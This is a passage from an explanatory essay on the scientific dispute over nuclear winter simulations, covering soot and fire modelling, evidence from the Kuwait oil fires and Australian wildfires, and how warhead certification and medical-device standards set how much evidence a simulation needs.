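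| Result | Coldest surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Small effects, lasting up to five years |

In the simulation by Mills and colleagues, killing frosts shortened the growing season in the main farming regions by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years. Hot soot in the upper atmosphere destroyed 20 to 50% of the ozone over populated areas. The surface stayed cold for more than 20 years, partly because the upper ocean had lost so much heat.

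The two groups disagree about the fires and the smoke, not the climate simulation. Both used the same climate model, a version of the Community Earth System Model, and when Reisner's group put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills had chosen, they found similar cooling. Because the groups shared a model, this agreement is not independent support for the simulated cooling.

In 2019 Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that Reisner's group had simulated a fire in suburban Atlanta, which had too little fuel for a firestorm. They added that the simulated air was dry, so no cloud could form in the plume and release the heat that pushes smoke higher. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, whereas the wartime fires burned for hours.

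In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's group accepted that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where rubble from collapsing concrete buildings would smother the flames. They also argued that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes from paper and other light fuel that burns early. They agreed that more research on clouds was needed, since a cloud can both lift smoke and rain it out.

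They also ran new simulations in which raising the fuel load from 10 to 40 kg per square metre doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 kg increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. If they are right, the simple product above exaggerates the effect of extra fuel. They added that their original figure of 3.7 million tonnes was probably 10 to 100 times too high, because they had assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot. Six times the corrected figure would be 0.2 to 2.2 million tonnes, less than half of what Mills assumed.

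Robock's group has the better argument about the choice of city and the missing clouds. The National Academies cite simulations in which moisture raises a plume by several kilometres. But Mills and colleagues chose the height of the smoke to match earlier studies of Hamburg and of a Canadian forest fire instead of simulating the fires, so their result cannot show that a modern city would send smoke that high.

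A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found conditions that produce each outcome. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), simulated fires burning 10 kg of fuel per square metre had no effect on average global climate, because rain soon removed the soot. With 160 kg per square metre and 100 fires like the historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface, but for about 4 years instead of the 8 to 15 in earlier studies. Livermore also designs nuclear weapons, so the laboratories' interests alone do not explain the disagreement.

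### Oil fires and wildfires as partial tests

In early 1991 the retreating Iraqi army set fire to 610 oil wells and other installations in Kuwait. Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who had proposed nuclear winter, had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to damage harvests across South Asia. The smoke did not rise that high. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reports measurements from two aircraft that flew through the smoke that May and June. The aircraft found no smoke above about 6 km, even 1,600 km downwind, and the stratosphere there begins at about 13 km. The fires produced about a twentieth of the soot in some worst-case predictions, and most particles probably stayed in the air for only days.

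The smoke blocked sunlight near the fires, as the theory requires. It absorbed 75 to 80% of the sun's radiation in parts of the Gulf, and Bahrain had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal.

The failed prediction counts against confident claims about how high smoke will rise, but only weakly against nuclear winter. Fires at hundreds of separate oil wells do not form a firestorm, and other scientists had correctly predicted that these fires were too weak to send smoke high. The wells also produced less soot, and at the measured 3,400 tonnes a day they would have taken four years to produce 5 million tonnes.

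The measurements did cast doubt on one input to the nuclear winter calculations of the time, the assumption that about 6% of burning oil turns into soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6% and 2.8% in two burning pools of oil, which resemble the likely wartime fires more closely than burning wells do. The calculations also assumed that oil would supply about a third of all the soot in a war, so using the average of the two measurements would cut the total soot by about a fifth.

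Wildfires have since provided evidence on the other side. Smoke from fires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere in 2017. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 climbed from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020 by absorbing sunlight, and some of it reached 35 km. Self-lofting has therefore been observed as well as simulated.

However, the Australian smoke differed from the smoke in many nuclear simulations. Modellers reproduced its rise by assuming that black carbon, the darkest part of soot, made up only 2 to 2.5% of the particles. Some simulations of nuclear war have used pure black carbon, which would heat up faster, rise higher and stay aloft longer. No one knows how much of the smoke from a burning city would be black carbon.

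The National Academies also used the Australian fires to estimate how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. Satellite data suggest that the fires emitted 7.5 ± 5 million tonnes of particles and that about 1.1 ± 0.9 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. After allowing for these uncertainties, the committee put the share at 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points. Mills and colleagues assumed that 80% of the soot would escape the first rain. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because many of the Australian fires did not form the storm clouds that carry smoke upwards.

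### What is still missing

The committee behind the 2025 report reviewed existing research and ran no simulations. Its scope excluded radioactive fallout. According to the National Academies, many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have. The committee proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that a country would use about half its stockpile.

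Even the better-tested links have gaps. Predictions of how the ocean would respond rely on a single model. No simulation of nuclear war yet includes the chlorine reactions on smoke particles that probably destroyed ozone after the Australian fires. Most crop research concerns gradual warming, and scientists cannot simply reverse its results to predict the effects of sudden cooling. Hunger would also depend on whether countries kept trading food, which no physical law determines.

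The committee concluded that scientists have done too little modelling and have tested their models too little. It recommended a series of comparison projects, one for each part of the chain, with each project giving the next a lower and an upper bound. These comparisons would show how much each part contributes to the uncertainty, but they cannot replace measurements of real fires.

Progress since then has been limited. *COMBUST* (2025) maps the combustible mass of buildings across the United States, which helps estimate fuel there but not in South Asia. CISAC's announcement of Toon's October lecture at Stanford University, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), states that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings and that no federal agency has started a research programme. Researchers continue to study later steps in the causal chain using old soot estimates. For example, *Impacts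 of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates skin cancer deaths from earlier simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, so its results hold only if those amounts are correct. A United Nations scientific panel is now preparing a new assessment, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

### Certifying warheads without exploding them

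The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. Every year, the directors of its three weapons laboratories must still tell the government whether the warheads in the stockpile are safe and reliable, and whether confirming this would require a nuclear test. They rely heavily on simulation, but they have much more evidence about the warheads than anyone has about nuclear winter.

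The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, and scientists can check their simulation programs against the records. Each year technicians take some warheads apart to look for signs of ageing. They can test most of the non-nuclear parts directly, and physicists study the materials and processes in separate experiments, including some at the National Ignition Facility. The question is also narrower, because scientists only have to predict whether ageing or replacement parts have changed a design that worked, not how a new kind of object will behave.

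The laboratories summarise their evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which compares two numbers:

confidence ratio = margin / uncertainty

The margin is how far a part's expected performance exceeds the lowest acceptable performance. If a part must deliver at least 70 units and the best estimate is 100, the margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 15, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, and the part should work even if the estimate is too high by the full uncertainty. If the ratio were below 1, the part might not work. Engineers can improve the ratio by increasing the margin or by learning more to reduce the uncertainty.

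The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of uncertainty used to calculate it. If the 15 units come from three independent sources of error of 10, 8 and 8, they combine as √(10² + 8² + 8²) ≈ 15. If all three errors could occur in full together, the uncertainty would be 26 and the ratio only 1.15. The part has about a 2% chance of falling short if the 15 units represent one standard deviation of a bell curve, but only about a 0.003% chance if they represent two.

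In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the laboratories had not agreed on how to define and apply the method. In 2009 a National Research Council committee judged the method sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories still used it differently and needed to document their reasoning better, including the expert judgement behind many of the uncertainties.

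Another weakness is that the uncertainty covers only errors that someone has thought of. The thin membrane that spoiled early fusion shots would not have lowered any ratio until physicists realised it mattered. The archive reduces this risk because the old explosions included every process, known or unknown, but it does so less as warheads age and engineers replace parts. The scientists also know the old results, so a program may reproduce them partly because it was tuned to do so.

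### Standards that ask for more evidence when errors cost more

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much testing a simulation needs when it is used to assess a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that builds on it in November 2023. Both begin with the exact question the simulation has to help answer. The assessor then judges the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the decision rests on the simulation rather than on other evidence, and on how much harm a wrong decision would do. The higher the risk, the more thorough the verification and validation should be.

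A simulation of how a pump damages blood cells may need only moderate validation if surgeons will use the pump for a few hours during an operation and laboratory tests with real blood support the simulation. The same program needs much stronger evidence if the pump will support a patient's heart for months and the manufacturer wants to rely mainly on the simulation.

The 2023 guidance recognises several kinds of evidence, including bench tests, comparisons with patients and the plausibility of the model's equations and assumptions. It classifies agreement with calibration data separately from validation. When the evidence falls short of what the risk requires, the developer can improve the model, collect more data, ask a narrower question or give the simulation less influence over the decision.

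Nuclear winter would be among the worst possible disasters, and nobody can collect data to validate the whole prediction. Scientists can still test individual steps in it, for instance by burning furnished concrete buildings and measuring the smoke. They can ask the narrower question of what 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would do. The evidence supports an answer to that question much better than it supports the claim that a particular war would put that much soot there. Governments can also avoid decisions that make sense only if one group's simulation is right.

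A regulator who doubts a simulation of a medical device can withhold approval, and patients keep their existing treatments. But a government that rejects the simulations of nuclear winter still has to plan on some assumption, and the assumption that the climate would be unharmed is no better validated. Hess argues that when millions of lives are at stake, people are obliged to assume the worst case until scientists resolve the dispute. This is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and it does not make the worst case more probable. Even a small probability may matter, though. If a given war had a 10% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, and that winter would kill a billion people, the expected toll would be 100 million deaths, within the range of 40 to 125 million that Toon and others have predicted from a larger war between India and Pakistan.
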